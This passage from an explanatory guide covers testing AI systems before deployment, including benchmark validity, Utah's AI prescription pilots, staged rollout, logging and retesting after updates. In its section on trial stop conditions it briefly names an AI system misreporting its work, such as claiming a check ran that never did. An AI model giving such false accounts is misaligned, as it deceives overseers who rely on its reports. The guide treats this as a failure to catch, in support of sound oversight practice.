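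artanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3)

and converting both ends back with the function tanh. For an observed correlation of .6, this gives:

| Candidates | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −.4 to .95 |
| 23 | .25 to .81 |
| 100 | .46 to .71 |

A firm that has tried six models can't tell from a correlation of .6 whether its test is excellent or worse than useless. This interval is also too narrow if the models are related, because the formula treats them as independent. Two versions of one developer's model may share most of their training data and many of their mistakes. If the six are three pairs of nearly identical models, the firm has little more information than it would get from three models, and with three the formula puts no limits on the correlation.

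*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 models from six families on four well-known benchmarks of common sense, and on eight other tasks that should require it, such as working out what someone falsely believes. It then predicted the results of one family of models from those of the other families. Adding benchmark scores to the models' size and general ability consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. Corrected versions of the benchmarks did no better. The eight tasks were themselves tests, so the study doesn't show how well the benchmarks predict work in real use.

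Safety benchmarks may be even harder to rely on. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often rank models differently. Researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, so there is usually no way to know which ranking to believe.

Evidence from actual use is mostly about individual cases. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) cites a hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had done well in its developer's validation. In use, it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. That system was not a language model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem with newer systems. In a study covering more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave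 some unsafe or ambiguous answers. These cases show that a good score doesn't guarantee good performance, but they don't show how closely scores and performance correlate across systems. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of that correlation.

Test results can also become less reliable over time. In the flight-delay experiment, the improved programs kept only a third of their gains when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested them on flights from the following year. The work a firm gives an AI system can also change from year to year, and so can the system. By the time the firm has a year of results, the vendor will probably have replaced the model that produced them.

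The firm can partly avoid this problem by comparing kinds of task instead of models. Suppose a system failed 2% of ordinary merges in the test and 20% of merges where two customers shared an email address. After 1,000 merges in service, the firm can check whether the failure rates are similar. If shared addresses cause few problems but misspelt surnames cause many, the test needs different merges. This comparison shows whether the test resembles the work, and the firm can make it with one system in a few months, though it doesn't produce a validity coefficient for choosing between systems.

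### Probation and staged use

A trial period lets an employer see a candidate's ordinary work over weeks instead of their best effort over an hour. People on probation still know that someone is judging them, and candidates with secure jobs may refuse to risk them for a trial. An AI system has no job to give up, so the firm can make the trial as long as necessary.

Utah has run such a trial for Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. To move on, the system must agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in the first stage and 99% in the second. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes the first stage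 as 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed eventually by random checks on about 10% of prescriptions. Counting each class separately is safer, because good decisions about blood pressure pills are weak evidence that the system will make good decisions about antidepressants.

After three months, the system was still in the first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. It makes sense to base progress on the number of cases reviewed, since three months without a serious incident might just mean few patients.

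These numbers can't rule out rare errors. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 renewals, there would be about a 53% chance of seeing none in the first 1,250. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because a physician who sees the system's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. Having some physicians decide without seeing it would give a fairer comparison.

In October 2026 Utah began a similar trial of a system from Nolla Health that writes new acne prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the trial to 12 months and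 to the services in a written proposal, which the company can change only with signed approval. The agreement also bars the company from excluding liability for harm in its terms of service, a clause worth copying because it gives the vendor a reason to report problems early.

### What to log, and when to widen or withdraw

The database firm could first have an employee approve every merge before it takes effect. The system would then merge records on its own, and an employee would check each merge the same day, while a backup still existed. Finally, a program would check every merge for missing orders, and an employee would check a random tenth of the merges for mistakes the program can't detect.

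For each merge, the firm should log the original records, the system's actions, its stated confidence, the result and the checker's verdict. It should also record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, so it can tell later whether a change caused a failure. It should rate each error by the harm it did or could have done, and log how long staff spend checking to see whether the system saves them time. The firm can test the checkers by occasionally slipping in a merge with a known mistake, since people who have approved 200 good merges may stop looking carefully.

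The firm should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the trial starts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of merges fail, it needs about 300 merges with no failures, 474 with one or 630 with two. It should choose one of these targets and keep to it. If it lets the system pass by meeting any of the three, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time will pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. At 3,000 merges a year, reaching the first target takes about five weeks. Restores happen once a year, so no trial period of reasonable length can test them, and the firm has to practise them on copies of the database.

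The standard should also rise as people check less of an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into full use, and warn that good scores do not replace continued monitoring.

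Some failures should end the trial at once, such as deleting records without a backup or reporting a check that never ran. If lesser errors exceed an agreed number, the firm can go back a stage. Random checks alone may be slow to reveal a problem. If the failure rate rose to 5%, an employee who checked six merges a week would need three to four weeks on average to find the first bad one. By then the system would have spoiled about ten merges, at a cost of $1,500. The firm can probably tolerate that loss, but not errors in structural changes at $50,000 each, so an employee should keep checking every structural change.

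### After an update

A new version of the model is in some respects a new candidate, and so is the old model with new instructions or different software around it. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced one model with a larger one from the same family, average results improved, but by more than twice as much with one agent as with the others. If they had compared a single run of each model, the smaller one would still have done better 28% of the time. The firm therefore can't assume that an upgrade will help its own set-up, and one run isn't enough to find out.

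When the model is updated, the firm should rerun the tests for every task with a minimum standard, along with every case that has gone wrong in service. It should run the old and new versions on the same tasks, several times each, to see which tasks had worse results as well as whether the average rose. It should also add new merges, because the developer may have seen the old ones, and repeat the tests of confidence and reporting, since a model can become better at merges but worse at reporting when one failed.

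If the new version passes, the firm can go back to having an employee check every merge the same day for the next 300 merges. It should keep the old version available until those checks are done, if the vendor allows it. The firm should also retest the system after making changes of its own. For example, if it buys another company and adds that company's customers to the database, the database may then contain kinds of duplicate records that neither the test nor the trial included.
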